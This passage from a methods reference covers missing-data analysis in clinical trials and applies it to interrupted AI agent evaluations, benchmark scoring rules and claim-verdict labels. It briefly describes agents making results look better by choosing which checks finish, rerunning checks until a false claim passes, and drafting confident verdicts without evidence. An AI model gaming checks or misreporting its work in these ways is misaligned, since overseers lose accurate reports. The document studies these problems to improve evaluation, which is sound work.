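An analysis of completers in effect assumes that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others in their group. The simplest alternative is to count them all as failures, which can be reasonable. Hopewell and colleagues quote a trial about quitting smoking whose researchers assumed that everyone who disappeared had gone back to cigarettes, then tested that assumption with two other methods. Counting missing patients as failures is cautious about the drug only when more of them are missing from the drug group, although people often call it cautious in general. Suppose a useless drug and a placebo are each given to 100 patients, and both groups have a 50%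 recovery rate. If chance removes 10 patients from the drug group and 20 from the placebo group, the rates become 45% and 40%, so the useless drug looks better than the placebo.

Carrying the last value forward means using each patient's condition at their last visit before they left the trial. In the table, 4 of the missing drug patients and 1 of the missing placebo patients are assumed to have felt well at that visit. The method assumes that nothing changed afterwards, which Hopewell and colleagues consider rarely true. If a disease steadily gets worse, patients who leave early are counted as still fairly healthy, so a drug that causes people to leave early can look protective.

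Multiple imputation makes fuller use of what the researchers know. They build a model that predicts the missing outcomes from the recorded data, and draw a plausible value for each missing patient at random from its predictions. They repeat this many times, often 20 or 50, analyse each completed data set and average the estimates. If W is the average variance within the m data sets, and B is the variance of the estimates between them, the variance of the final estimate is

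W + (1 + 1/m)B

The second term accounts for the uncertainty in the guesses. Researchers who fill in each gap only once omit this term, so their results look more precise than they are.

In the example, suppose all the missing patients began with severe pain. Of the severe patients who stayed, 9 of 30 recovered on the drug (30%) and 8 of 40 on the placebo (20%). A model that uses severity will predict about 6 recoveries among the 20 missing drug patients and 2 among the 10 missing placebo patients, for a difference of +7. A model that uses only each patient's group gives +10 on average, the same as among the completers. Multiple imputation helps here only because the researchers recorded something that explains who left. Its usual form assumes that the data are missing at random, so it would still be wrong if the severe patients who left did worse than the severe patients who stayed.

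In a tipping-point analysis, researchers ask how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If 5 of the missing placebo patients and only 2 of the 20 missing drug patients recovered, the drug's advantage disappears. If only 2 of the missing placebo patients recovered, as the model predicts, the drug keeps an advantage even if none of the missing drug patients did. Someone who knows the disease can then judge which combinations are plausible. Researchers in a hip trial quoted by Hopewell and colleagues did something similar by assuming that missing patients scored up to nine points worse than the imputation predicted.

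Best-worst bounds make no assumption about the missing patients. The true difference for these 200 patients must lie between −7 and +23 percentage points. Because that range includes zero, the data alone don't show whether the drug group did better. The width of the range is the sum of the shares of patients missing from the two groups, 20% and 10%.

The bounds don't account for chance. The 95% confidence interval for the completers alone runs from about −5 to +25, so this trial would be inconclusive even if the dropouts caused no bias. With chance included, the bounds widen to roughly −21 to +36. A trial ten times as large with the same percentages would narrow the completers' interval to between +5 and +15, which looks like a clear success, but the bounds would still run from −7 to +23 because recruiting more patients reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. Reducing the rest requires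 tracing the missing patients.

Combining multiple imputation with a tipping-point analysis is usually most informative, because it gives a best estimate and shows what could overturn it. Bounds are most useful when few outcomes are missing. With 1% missing from each group, they would be only two percentage points wide, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

### What a trial report has to disclose

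A reader can repeat these calculations only if the report gives the numbers. Many medical journals use the CONSORT checklist for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists its current 30 items, which cover what researchers should report but not how they should analyse a trial.

For each group, researchers have to report how many patients were assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment and how many were included in the main analysis. They also have to report losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons, because losing 20 patients to nausea raises a different concern from losing 20 when a clinic closes. CONSORT strongly recommends a flow diagram.

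The 2025 version has new items on who is included in each analysis, and in which group, and on how the researchers handled missing data. Under a revised item, researchers should report both the number of patients with available data for each main and secondary outcome and the number analysed. The two numbers can differ because imputation lets researchers analyse 100 patients when they measured only 80.

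Researchers also have to explain any interim analyses (looks at the results while the trial is running), any rules for stopping early, and why the trial ended. Readers can then tell whether the results led to the decision to stop. Hopewell and colleagues describe two trials that ended early. Researchers stopped a trial of male circumcision after collecting about 63% of the planned follow-up because the benefit had passed a strict statistical threshold. A vaccine trial stopped for a reason unrelated to its results, because supply problems forced a nationwide change of vaccine.

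Stopping a trial early because of good results tends to exaggerate the benefit, since researchers are more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. A review of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit found a median of only 66 events per trial, such as deaths or infections, and the trials with fewer events reported much larger effects. The reports of 48 trials didn't disclose whether a stopping rule had guided the decision.

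### Why a trial stopped matters more than that it stopped

Trial registries are public databases in which researchers record their plans and progress. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, defines its study statuses in *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions*. A "completed" study ended normally. A "terminated" study stopped early and won't resume, while a "suspended" study stopped early but may resume. A "withdrawn" study stopped before its first participant enrolled, so it has no patient data. None of these statuses indicates whether the treatment worked. A separate field, limited to 160 characters, gives the reason a study stopped.

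That reason can be futility, meaning that an interim analysis made the hoped-for result look unlikely. Suppose researchers plan to enrol 500 patients in each group and hope that a drug will raise recovery from 50% to 60%. Halfway through, 125 of 250 patients have recovered in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 points, which excludes the 10-point benefit. The full trial would have about a 0.3% chance of showing a significant benefit if the drug does nothing, and only about a 30% chance even if the drug has the full hoped-for effect. If the researchers stop here, they have learned that a 10-point benefit is unlikely, but a 5-point benefit is still possible.

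Now suppose they stop after 26 patients in each group because they can't find any more, and 13 in each group have recovered. The observed difference is again zero, but the interval runs from −27 to +27 percentage points, so the results are compatible with large benefit or large harm. The stop is no evidence about the drug either, because the results didn't cause it. The registry would list both trials as "terminated".

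Clinical trials stop early because of poor recruitment much more often than because of futility. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. They counted a trial as discontinued if its investigators described it that way or if it recruited less than 90% of the planned patients. Of the 347 trials, 108 (31%) were discontinued. The reason was poor recruitment for 49 of them, organisational or strategic decisions for 13, futility for 12, harm for 6 and benefit for 5. For another 17, the reason was unclear. Only 23 of the 108, about one in five, are known to have stopped because of their own results, so "discontinued" usually doesn't mean that the treatment failed.

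The categories overlap somewhat, since 12 of the 49 trials with poor recruitment also had another reported reason, most often COVID-19. But the overall pattern has been stable. Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues (2022) found in *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* that 98 (30%) of an earlier group of 326 trials, approved in 2012, were discontinued, 36 for poor recruitment and 16 for futility. Among trials approved between 2000 and 2003, about 28% were discontinued.

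Readers often can't find out why a trial stopped early. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* covers 112 discontinued trials, of which 53 had no reason listed on ClinicalTrials.gov. Even after emailing the investigators, the researchers had a reason for only 71 of the 112.

Results are also harder to find for trials that stopped for poor recruitment. In the 2016 group, 30 of these 49 trials had made their results public by about eight and a half years after approval, compared with all 12 of the trials that stopped for futility. The 19 without public results probably had too few patients to answer their questions alone, but Speich and colleagues note that data from such trials can still be useful when researchers combine several studies. Combining trials in this way made the value of the clot-dissolving drugs clear.

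## Do the rules for dropouts carry over to interrupted agent runs?

Suppose an agent plans 100 checks and finishes 60. In trial terms, the 100 planned checks are the assigned patients and the 60 finished checks are the completers. Running out of money or losing a server happens after assignment, just as stopping a drug or moving abroad does. An intention-to-treat analysis would keep all 100 checks. That works well for judging the agent, but it can mislead readers about the claims, because the simplest way to keep an unfinished check is to count it as a failure, and readers easily take a failed check for a refuted claim.

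### Matching the terms

Zhang (2026) applies the ICH guideline to agents in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of experiments on whether an agent does better with an added component, such as a search tool or a "skill" (a stored procedure that the agent can load). Zhang argues that evaluators, like trial designers, should define exactly what they are estimating, including how they handle intercurrent events. Zhang's examples include infrastructure failures, exhausted step or token budgets, and runs in which the agent loads a skill and then ignores it.

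Leaving the budget unspecified can change the conclusion. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which extra help improved a web agent's results, but the gain could disappear when the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10. An evaluator can fairly report both that the help works and that more steps would have worked as well, but these are answers to different questions, and a reader needs to know which one the experiment addressed.

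Zhang lists exhausted budgets and infrastructure failures together, but ICH's distinction between intercurrent events and missing data can separate them. Whether an event counts as an intercurrent event or a cause of missing data depends on the question being asked. Suppose each check has a budget of $50.

| What happened | What does the agent achieve for $50? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
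| The agent spent $50 without getting a result | Known: it did not deliver | Result missing |
| The agent's own code used up the memory and crashed the machine | Known: it did not deliver | Result missing |
| The cloud provider had an outage after $20 | Result missing | Result missing |
| The verifier was overloaded and never replied | Result missing | Result missing |

Running out of money is an outcome like any other when the question is about the agent. But if the question is about the claim, all four events count as missing data, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the agent's budget or the provider's servers.

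### One set of checks, two questions

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair 100 bugs. For each bug, the agent writes a patch and claims that it works. The check is a long series of tests. The tests pass for 45 patches and fail for 15, and for the other 40 they don't finish before the budget runs out.

The patches passed 75% of the finished checks but 45% of the planned ones. The best-worst bounds on the true share of working patches are 45%, if none of the 40 untested patches work, and 85%, if all of them do.

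A manager deciding whether to use the agent again can reasonably use the 45% figure, because the company wanted 100 tested patches and got 45 that it can use. Counting the 40 unfinished checks as failures is what ICH calls a composite strategy, since success now means "the patch works and the agent showed it within the budget". If the manager left out unfinished checks instead, an agent could raise its pass rate by never finishing the hard ones.

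The manager's rule changes if the agent's job is to test other people's claims. A sound refutation is then also a useful result, so the agent delivered 60 useful results out of 100.

An engineer who wants to know which patches are broken has a different question. If the tests are good enough for a failure to count, there is evidence against 15 patches. An engineer who also counts the 40 unfinished checks as failures would reject 55 patches, including 40 in which nobody has found anything wrong.

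Imputation can improve the manager's estimate. Suppose half the bugs were in small programs and half in large ones. In the small programs, 45 of the 50 checks finished and 39 passed. In the large programs, where the tests take longer, only 15 of 50 finished and 6 passed. If the untested patches work as often as the tested ones in programs of the same size, about 18 of the 40 work, and the overall success rate is about 63%. As in a trial, this estimate is right only if nothing besides program size connects finishing with passing.

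The same calculation is much less useful to the engineer. It gives an untested patch in a large program a 40% chance of working, which is a reason to run the tests but doesn't show whether the patch works. Trial researchers rarely need to know whether a particular patient recovered, as long as they get the average right. But the reader of an agent's report may be about to act on a specific claim, and a good estimate of the average isn't enough to establish whether that claim is true.

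### What evaluators do when a run stops

People who run benchmarks for agents face the manager's question, and they have answered it in several ways.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 146 problems in analysing maps of gene activity in tissue and graded every run as either a pass or a fail. In 119 runs the agent used up its 100 steps, and all of these were graded as fails. They were all runs of two Grok models, which made more than seven formatting errors per problem on average and spent their steps correcting them. Manual inspection confirmed that the models were at fault and not the software around them, so the failures are a fair measure of those agents. But if the agents had been testing a new biological claim, these runs would have been no evidence against it.

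In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. To separate the agent's failures from those with other causes, they kept the runs that passed, gave a wrong answer or hit the time limit. They removed the runs that ended in other infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total. These errors can include provider interruptions, login errors and sandbox crashes.

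Removing such runs doesn't bias the pass rate if the errors occur at random, like the broken freezer in a trial. But 27% of the runs is a large share to make that assumption about. If 60% of the remaining runs passed, the rate for all the runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the removed runs would have passed.

It can also be hard to tell whether the agent or its environment caused a failure. In the previous version of Terminal-Bench, some memory limits were so tight that even the reference solution reached them. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the company Z.ai repaired the tasks' computing environments, in some cases by installing a missing utility that the agent needed to avoid crashing. Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%, so earlier evaluators had counted faults in the environment as failures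 by the model. On one task, a fault inflated the pass rate instead. A faulty build left the verifier with no correct answer to compare against, and it passed work that it should have rejected. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

In the runs that Buchanan and colleagues kept, time limits caused much more trouble than crashes. Over half of the failed runs ended because time ran out. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. Many of the failures in Terminus-2, the slower harness, were therefore runs that needed more time. Those failures matter to someone paying by the hour, but they are little evidence of what the model can do.

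Buchanan and colleagues also graded whatever a timed-out agent had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks such as parsing financial filings. They stop each run after five hours and score the files in its output folder, or give it a zero if there are none. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest.

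Grading whatever files an interrupted run leaves behind resembles carrying a patient's last value forward. It makes more sense for agents than for patients when the file is the product, because half a spreadsheet may have some value. But the score then depends partly on how the agent saves its work. In Agents' Last Exam, Codex runs that hit the limit scored almost as well as other Codex runs (35.1 against 36.8), while Terminus runs that hit it scored zero, against 35.8 for other Terminus runs. When the output is a research claim, the agent may also have drafted its conclusion before the test finished, leaving a confident verdict with no evidence behind it.

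Sun and colleagues count timeouts in the scores but leave them out when they classify why agents fail, because they consider a timeout to reflect the environment and not the agent's reasoning. These choices are consistent because the scores and the classification address different questions. A timeout matters to a client who needs the work within five hours, but it shows a researcher little about what the agent misunderstood.

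*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes experiments on Terminal-Bench in which the verifier still checks the work of an agent that timed out, and that work can earn full marks. If the verifier itself times out, however, the score is zero. This rule is harder to defend than the others, even for judging the agent, because the work may be perfect. A zero is fair only when the agent's solution made the verifier slow.

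All of these rules are easier to interpret if the evaluator records why each run ended. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGIBenchmark* for 1,080 runs by 15 models, so that readers can tell a lost connection from a bad decision. They also tested what happens when an interruption leaves the agent unsure whether an operation, such as a booking, went through. In some runs, the first attempt at the operation returned an ambiguous reply. When the operation had gone through, agents completed the task in 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When it had not, they completed only 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither managed to look up what had happened nor retried successfully. An agent's account of which steps finished may therefore be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

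Applied to the 100 patches, the rules give very different headlines:

| What the evaluator does with the 40 unfinished checks | Where evaluators do this | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | SpatialBench | 45% |
| Grade what the agent left behind | Terminal-Bench (timeouts), Agents' Last Exam | About 50%, if 11.8% pass |
| Leave them out | Terminal-Bench (infrastructure errors) | 75% |
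| Report best and worst cases | Standard in missing-data analysis | 45% to 85% |

### Long runs are more likely to be cut off

The choice between these rules matters more because interruptions usually don't affect all runs equally. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Half of the runs took more than about four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours. Agents that struggle with a game generally play for longer, so a server failure is more likely to interrupt them. An interruption is therefore evidence about how well the run was going, as dropout is when patients leave because they feel worse.

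Other records also suggest that limits more often interrupt runs that are failing or attempting hard tasks. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) reanalysed published logs from several projects. In a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586, so a limit of 50,000 would mostly have stopped runs that were going to fail anyway. In logs from a theorem prover, all 44 attempts that took one step succeeded, but only 74 of the 864 longer ones did. In Agents' Last Exam, 6.4% of runs on the hardest tasks hit the time limit, about twice the share on the easiest.

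But an evaluator can't safely assume that a run was failing just because it was long. In SpatialBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26% of the time when it took a single step and 50% when it took six or more. A tight limit on steps would have cut off its better runs.

Rerunning the interrupted runs can make the bias worse. Suppose an agent solves a game within two hours half the time and otherwise fails after 20 hours. It plays 100 games at once, and the computer restarts after ten hours, when the agent has solved about 50. If the evaluator keeps those results and reruns the other 50 games, the agent solves about 25 of them, for a score of 75%, even though its real success rate is 50%.

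Rodionov's rule avoids this. If one of the 25 games in a block has a failure that can't be repaired, the evaluator discards the whole block and starts again. Rodionov applied the rule once, after a computer restarted before half the games in a block had finished, and threw out the completed games as well.

The rule works when an interruption stops every run at once, but not when runs are interrupted separately. Suppose each run has a separate 2% chance of being interrupted in each hour. A two-hour run then finishes 96% of the time and a 20-hour run 67% of the time. If the evaluator reruns each interrupted run until it finishes, the success rate comes out at 59% instead of 50%. Repeating the whole block until all 25 runs finish also gives 59%, because the accepted block still contains only runs that weren't interrupted. Getting such a block would also take well over 100 attempts.

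For separate failures, the better remedy is to continue the interrupted run, much as trial researchers keep measuring patients who stop treatment. Rodionov also did this, using a supervising program that restarted the agent up to ten times if its process crashed or went silent for more than 30 minutes. The game and the agent's files stayed intact, and the run stayed in the analysis. The interruption may still have set the agent back, because it began a new conversation and had to work out from the files where it had been.

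### What published scores leave out

A reader can correct for unfinished runs only if the evaluator says how many there were. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 widely used repositories for scoring or training agents and language models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score.

In 31 cases, the code dropped failures without any visible count. In 11, it included serious failures in the score, and in 9 it logged them but not beside the result. The total is 51 because one repository handles two tests differently. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, came closest to being an exception because it shows errors by default, but a commonly used setting turns this off, and then no count appears.

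Some repositories mix several rules with no note explaining this. SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether agents can fix bugs in real software, keeps a run in the total as a failure if its container crashes, but drops the run from the total if the agent submits an empty patch. In OpenAI's code for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, any response that the program can't parse gets the label "not attempted". The reported accuracy covers only attempted questions, so a model that avoids every doubtful question can look extremely accurate.

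Developers also use such code to train models, so the confusion can affect the agent as well as the report. In one training library, a run gets a score of zero if the scoring program crashes, and that zero is included in the average used to judge the other runs in its group. The code of ToolBench, a project that trains models to use tools, instead randomly labels some abandoned attempts as valid, and the model then learns from them.

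The audit covers code, not results, so it doesn't show how much these choices distort scores in general. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories by category rather than at random. But they give one case where the effect is known. Two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, attempted the same 500 SWE-bench problems with the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if the evaluator counts missing patches as failures and by 13.3 if it leaves them out.

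With those numbers, a reader can also calculate bounds on Agentless's lead, which the two scores alone would not allow. If all of SWE-agent's missing patches would have worked and none of Agentless's would have, the lead shrinks to 5.6 points. In the opposite case, it grows to 16.4 points. Agentless stays ahead in both cases, so the missing patches affect the size of its lead but not the ranking.

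Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each result. A rollout is the record of one run: what the agent did, what came back and how the run ended. The card contains these records, the rule that turned them into a score, and a "drops manifest", which lists what the analysis read, which runs or fields it filtered out, and what it merged. The record shows failures as changes of status, so a crash is logged too. For the 100 patches, the manifest would show that 40 runs had no test result, and any reader could calculate the 45%, the 75% and the bounds.

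The authors have released 21 such cards, built from existing public data. They acknowledge that a card doesn't stop anyone from choosing a flattering measure or publishing only the good runs. A card also can't recover a test that never finished, but it does keep readers from mistaking the gap for a result.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Trial researchers can only estimate how a patient who stopped a drug would have done on it. Agent runs can be restarted, so an evaluator who wants to know what an agent would have done with more time can often give it more time, as Buchanan and colleagues did. This makes an unfinished check harder to excuse when its answer matters, and giving the agent more time is usually a better use of effort than elaborate imputation.

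However, rerunning an interrupted check doesn't reveal how the original run would have ended, because the same model can take a different path each time. A rerun may also be expensive, and the test may have changed in the meantime. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair, 12 had broken because software packages, websites or other outside resources changed after release. It can also be tempting to rerun checks that finished but gave an unwelcome result. If a check has a 5% false-positive rate, an agent that repeats it up to ten times and keeps the best result has a 40% chance of "confirming" a false claim.

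A second difference is that nobody randomised the claims. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps randomised groups comparable, but a single agent's list of claims has no comparison group, and the agent usually wrote the list itself. Keeping all 100 claims in the total still describes the work accurately, but a pass rate of 45% or 75% doesn't estimate how often such claims are true in general. The trial logic applies more directly when two agents attempt the same tasks. The evaluator should then compare them on every task, including those that only one finished.

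The most serious difference is that the agent can influence which checks finish. Unlike a patient who leaves a trial, it also writes the report. It decides how to divide its budget, which check to run first and when to give up, and it may see early results before deciding. If it abandons a comparison after three disappointing training runs, the log may show only that the budget ran out later. Even without any bad intention, an agent that starts with the checks that look easiest will finish a set that makes its work look better than it is.

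Zhang discusses the same problem for skills. In a study by Cho and Park, agents succeeded more often in runs where they retrieved a skill than in runs where they didn't. Yet on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did better with skills switched off. The agents had tended to retrieve skills on easier tasks. According to Zhang, even the second comparison is confounded, because chance events within a run can affect both whether the agent retrieves a skill and whether it succeeds. Comparing finished and unfinished checks has the same weakness, because the agent partly determines which checks it finishes.

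An evaluator can reduce this influence by having the harness run the checks in random order. If one budget covers all 100 checks and runs out after 60, the finished checks are close to a random sample, and their 75% pass rate is a fair estimate for the rest. This doesn't work if each check has its own time limit, because the slow checks will go unfinished whatever the order.

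## Which status categories should a report use?

An evaluator can estimate what share of an agent's unfinished checks would have passed, but a reader who wants to act on one claim needs a label for that claim. The label has to show whether the agent found evidence against the claim or ran out of money before it finished checking. Fact-checkers and developers of logic software faced this problem first, and their terms already cover most of the categories a report needs.

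### Labels that already exist

*FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) contains 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other people then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". By definition, the last label means that nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim. But the instructions advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, so the label can also mean that the annotator ran out of time. Expert annotators later searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of the relevant sentences, although many of the sentences they missed were extra evidence for easily supported claims.

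The FEVER instructions were strict about refutation. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer didn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have both nationalities. The right label was "not enough info" unless there was more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

*AVeriTeC* (2023), a later dataset, uses real claims from the web and adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", for claims that have both supporting and refuting evidence, according to *AMREx* (2024). The four labels work well as verdicts, but none shows how the search for evidence ended.

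SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, report inconclusive searches separately from negative findings. For example, to find out whether a bank's software can ever produce a negative balance, an engineer describes the software in formulas, adds the condition "the balance is below zero" and runs the solver. In the SMT-LIB (2026) standard, "sat" means that the solver found a case that meets all the conditions, "unsat" means that it established there is none, and "unknown" means that the search was inconclusive.

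An engineer who gets "unknown" can ask why. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, a guide to one widely used solver, describes a separate command for this, and cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* lists the possible reasons, including a time limit, a memory limit, an unsupported feature and a method that can't handle every problem of this kind. The reason affects what the engineer should do next, because more time may help after a timeout but won't help with an unsupported feature.

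Automated theorem provers have a more detailed list. In TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, "Theorem" means that the conjecture follows from the assumptions, and "CounterSatisfiable" means that the assumptions can hold when the conjecture doesn't. Separate codes cover other cases, including "Timeout", "MemoryOut", "GaveUp", "Error", "NotTried" and "InProgress". Unverified solutions and solutions that failed verification also have separate codes.

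The list distinguishes two kinds of negative answer that research reports often merge. "CounterSatisfiable" means that the conjecture doesn't follow from the assumptions. For example, if the only assumption is that every dog is a mammal, it doesn't follow that every mammal is a dog. "CounterTheorem" is stronger and means that the assumptions imply the conjecture is false. An agent that has shown only that its evidence doesn't establish a claim has the first kind of answer, and should not write as if it had shown the claim to be false.

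### How three recent systems handle unfinished checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that splits an agent's completed work into claims and plans checks for each one. A check can hold, refute the claim, be unavailable because the saved copy of the agent's files can't support it, or fail. Crashes, timeouts and garbled output all count as "failed", so they are never evidence in either direction. Ordinary code, not a language model, then combines the outcomes:

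- "Refuted" if a required check found conclusive evidence against the claim, even if other checks crashed.
- "Verified" if every check held.
- "Partial" if every check that could run held but at least one was unavailable.
- "Unverified" in all other cases, such as when a check failed and none refuted the claim.

The agent's final result can also be "supported", which means all its checks held but some of the evidence was limited. The system then lists the assumptions a sceptic would have to accept. Limited evidence can never refute a claim, which is a much stricter rule than the one discussed earlier, where a fruitless literature search was enough for "refute".

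The system ranks statuses, from lowest to highest, as "refuted", "unverified", "partial" and "verified". Because claims often depend on other claims, it caps each claim's status at the lowest status among the claims it relies on. Suppose an agent argues that photographs became blurry because the new routine shrinks them twice. If the check on the double shrinking crashed, the blurriness claim can't rank above "unverified". The final result is exempt from this cap because the system checks it directly against the task's requirements.

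The rule works well for unverified claims but badly for refuted ones. If the routine turns out to shrink each photograph only once, the system marks the blurriness claim as refuted too, although the photographs may be blurry for another reason. This does little harm in Agent-as-a-Verifier, where the ranking of candidate solutions ignores intermediate claims. In a research report, where people read each claim separately, the rule would produce false refutations.

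Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench by having it choose among five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, it ranked a passing attempt first or joint first 30 times, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the attempts. The improvement can't all be credited to the labels, because the system also ran its own checks and the scoring method didn't. In two of the six tasks it missed, the decisive checks could not run and every attempt was labeled "unverified", which was accurate but didn't help it choose.

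Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, took a simpler approach. Their system, Sauron, checks an agent's work against criteria such as "the stored house-fund goal is $20,000" and grades each one "met" or "unmet". Both grades normally require verified evidence. By default, a group of four related criteria gets 50 turns, 850,000 tokens and 30 minutes. When one of these limits runs out, the model has one more turn to decide from the evidence it has already verified. Sauron then grades any undecided criteria "unmet" and marks them as missing evidence.

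Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that an exhausted budget doesn't show that the agent violated a criterion, and they call "unmet" the conservative default. It is conservative only when the criterion describes something good. Some of Sauron's criteria describe bad behaviour, such as taking an action without permission. For these, "unmet" means that the agent behaved properly, so an unfinished check is recorded as good behaviour. The marker is the only sign of the problem, and it is lost when someone averages the grades or uses them to train a model.

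Few errors on their main test came from this default. Sauron disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion. But the researchers had used a separate set of similar tasks to choose large enough budgets. An agent running open-ended experiments will probably run out of budget more often.

A verdict can also change after a model reaches it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) studies a fact-checker in which a language model reads the evidence and chooses one of four verdicts like AVeriTeC's. A program then checks the model's reply against validation rules. For example, a "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked as refuting the claim. If the reply breaks a rule, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

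One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". A reader would assume that evidence was lacking, although the system had all the evidence it needed.

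In a test on 293 claims whose evidence was easy to find, 34 claims that should have been labeled "supported" or "refuted" were labeled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide 15, and the program's rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. A rule about quoted statements did the most harm, withholding ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. In one case, the rule was triggered because the program mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a verb of speaking.

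Pavlíček and colleagues recommend publishing both the verdict from before validation and the final one. They don't recommend dropping the rules, since a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of little use. They record crashes and malformed replies as a separate outcome, never as "not enough information".

### A scheme with two fields

No existing standard combines these features. The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis of them, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

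Each check gets one of the five execution statuses described at the start, and each claim gets one of the four verdicts.

The reason for stopping is like the explanation cvc5 gives when it returns "unknown". The harness should fill in this reason from its own log, because the agent may have guessed wrong about why a run ended.

A count such as "40 of 1,000 cases" shows how much of the planned work was done and prevents the agent from presenting a partial search as a complete one. Sauron has a similar safeguard for criteria containing words like "all" or "none". In large groups, a separate model call checks whether the evidence covers every instance or only some.

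The power calculation described earlier gives the smallest effect the check could detect. For a search, the equivalent is the probability that it would have found the item if the item existed.

The last entry states what would settle the claim. This shows readers whether the check is unfinished and needs more time, or is weak and needs a better design. It also makes "undecided" harder to use as an excuse, because the agent has to say what is missing.

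If a rule or a reviewer changes a verdict, the record keeps the old one and the reason for the change.

For a claim with a single check, only some combinations make sense:

| Execution status | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Yes | Yes, on positive evidence or a null result from a check with high power | Yes | Yes, if the check was too weak |
| Interrupted or crashed | Only if the results so far are enough to settle it | Only if the results so far are enough to settle it | Only if sound results already point both ways | Yes, the usual verdict |
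| Never started | No | No | No | Always |
| Invalid | No | No | No | Always |

When a claim has several checks, the verdict depends on the sound evidence from all of them.

The completed record below for the image classifier assumes that the agent planned fifty training runs with each resizing routine and ran out of budget halfway.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new resizing routine lowered the classifier's accuracy |
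| Check | Train the classifier 50 times with each routine and compare the average accuracies |
| Execution status | Interrupted |
| Reason for stopping | The budget ran out; the agent had not looked at the results |
| Work done | 50 of 100 runs, 25 with each routine |
| Result so far | Accuracy is 0.9 points higher with the old routine (95% interval: −0.2 to +2.0) |
| Smallest detectable effect | 1.6 points with 80% power; 1.1 points if all the runs finish |
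| Verdict | Undecided |
| What would settle it | The remaining 50 runs, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.8 points |

If the difference stays at 0.9 points in the full comparison, the interval will exclude zero and support the claim. If it falls below 0.2 points, the comparison will rule out a loss of a full point, the smallest loss that matters to the company. Anything in between will leave the claim undecided, and the agent will need more runs than it planned.

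### Hard cases

A check can find a counterexample before it crashes, and the record should then include both "crashed" and "refuted". In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, an agent wrote a short program to compute a certain property of a matrix, a grid of numbers. The program got full marks on the benchmark, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer failed the task's own test. If the verifier's computer had crashed right afterwards with thousands of inputs still to try, the claim that the program works for every permitted matrix would still be refuted, because anyone can rerun the program on the matrix that breaks it. A separate claim about how often the program fails would be undecided.

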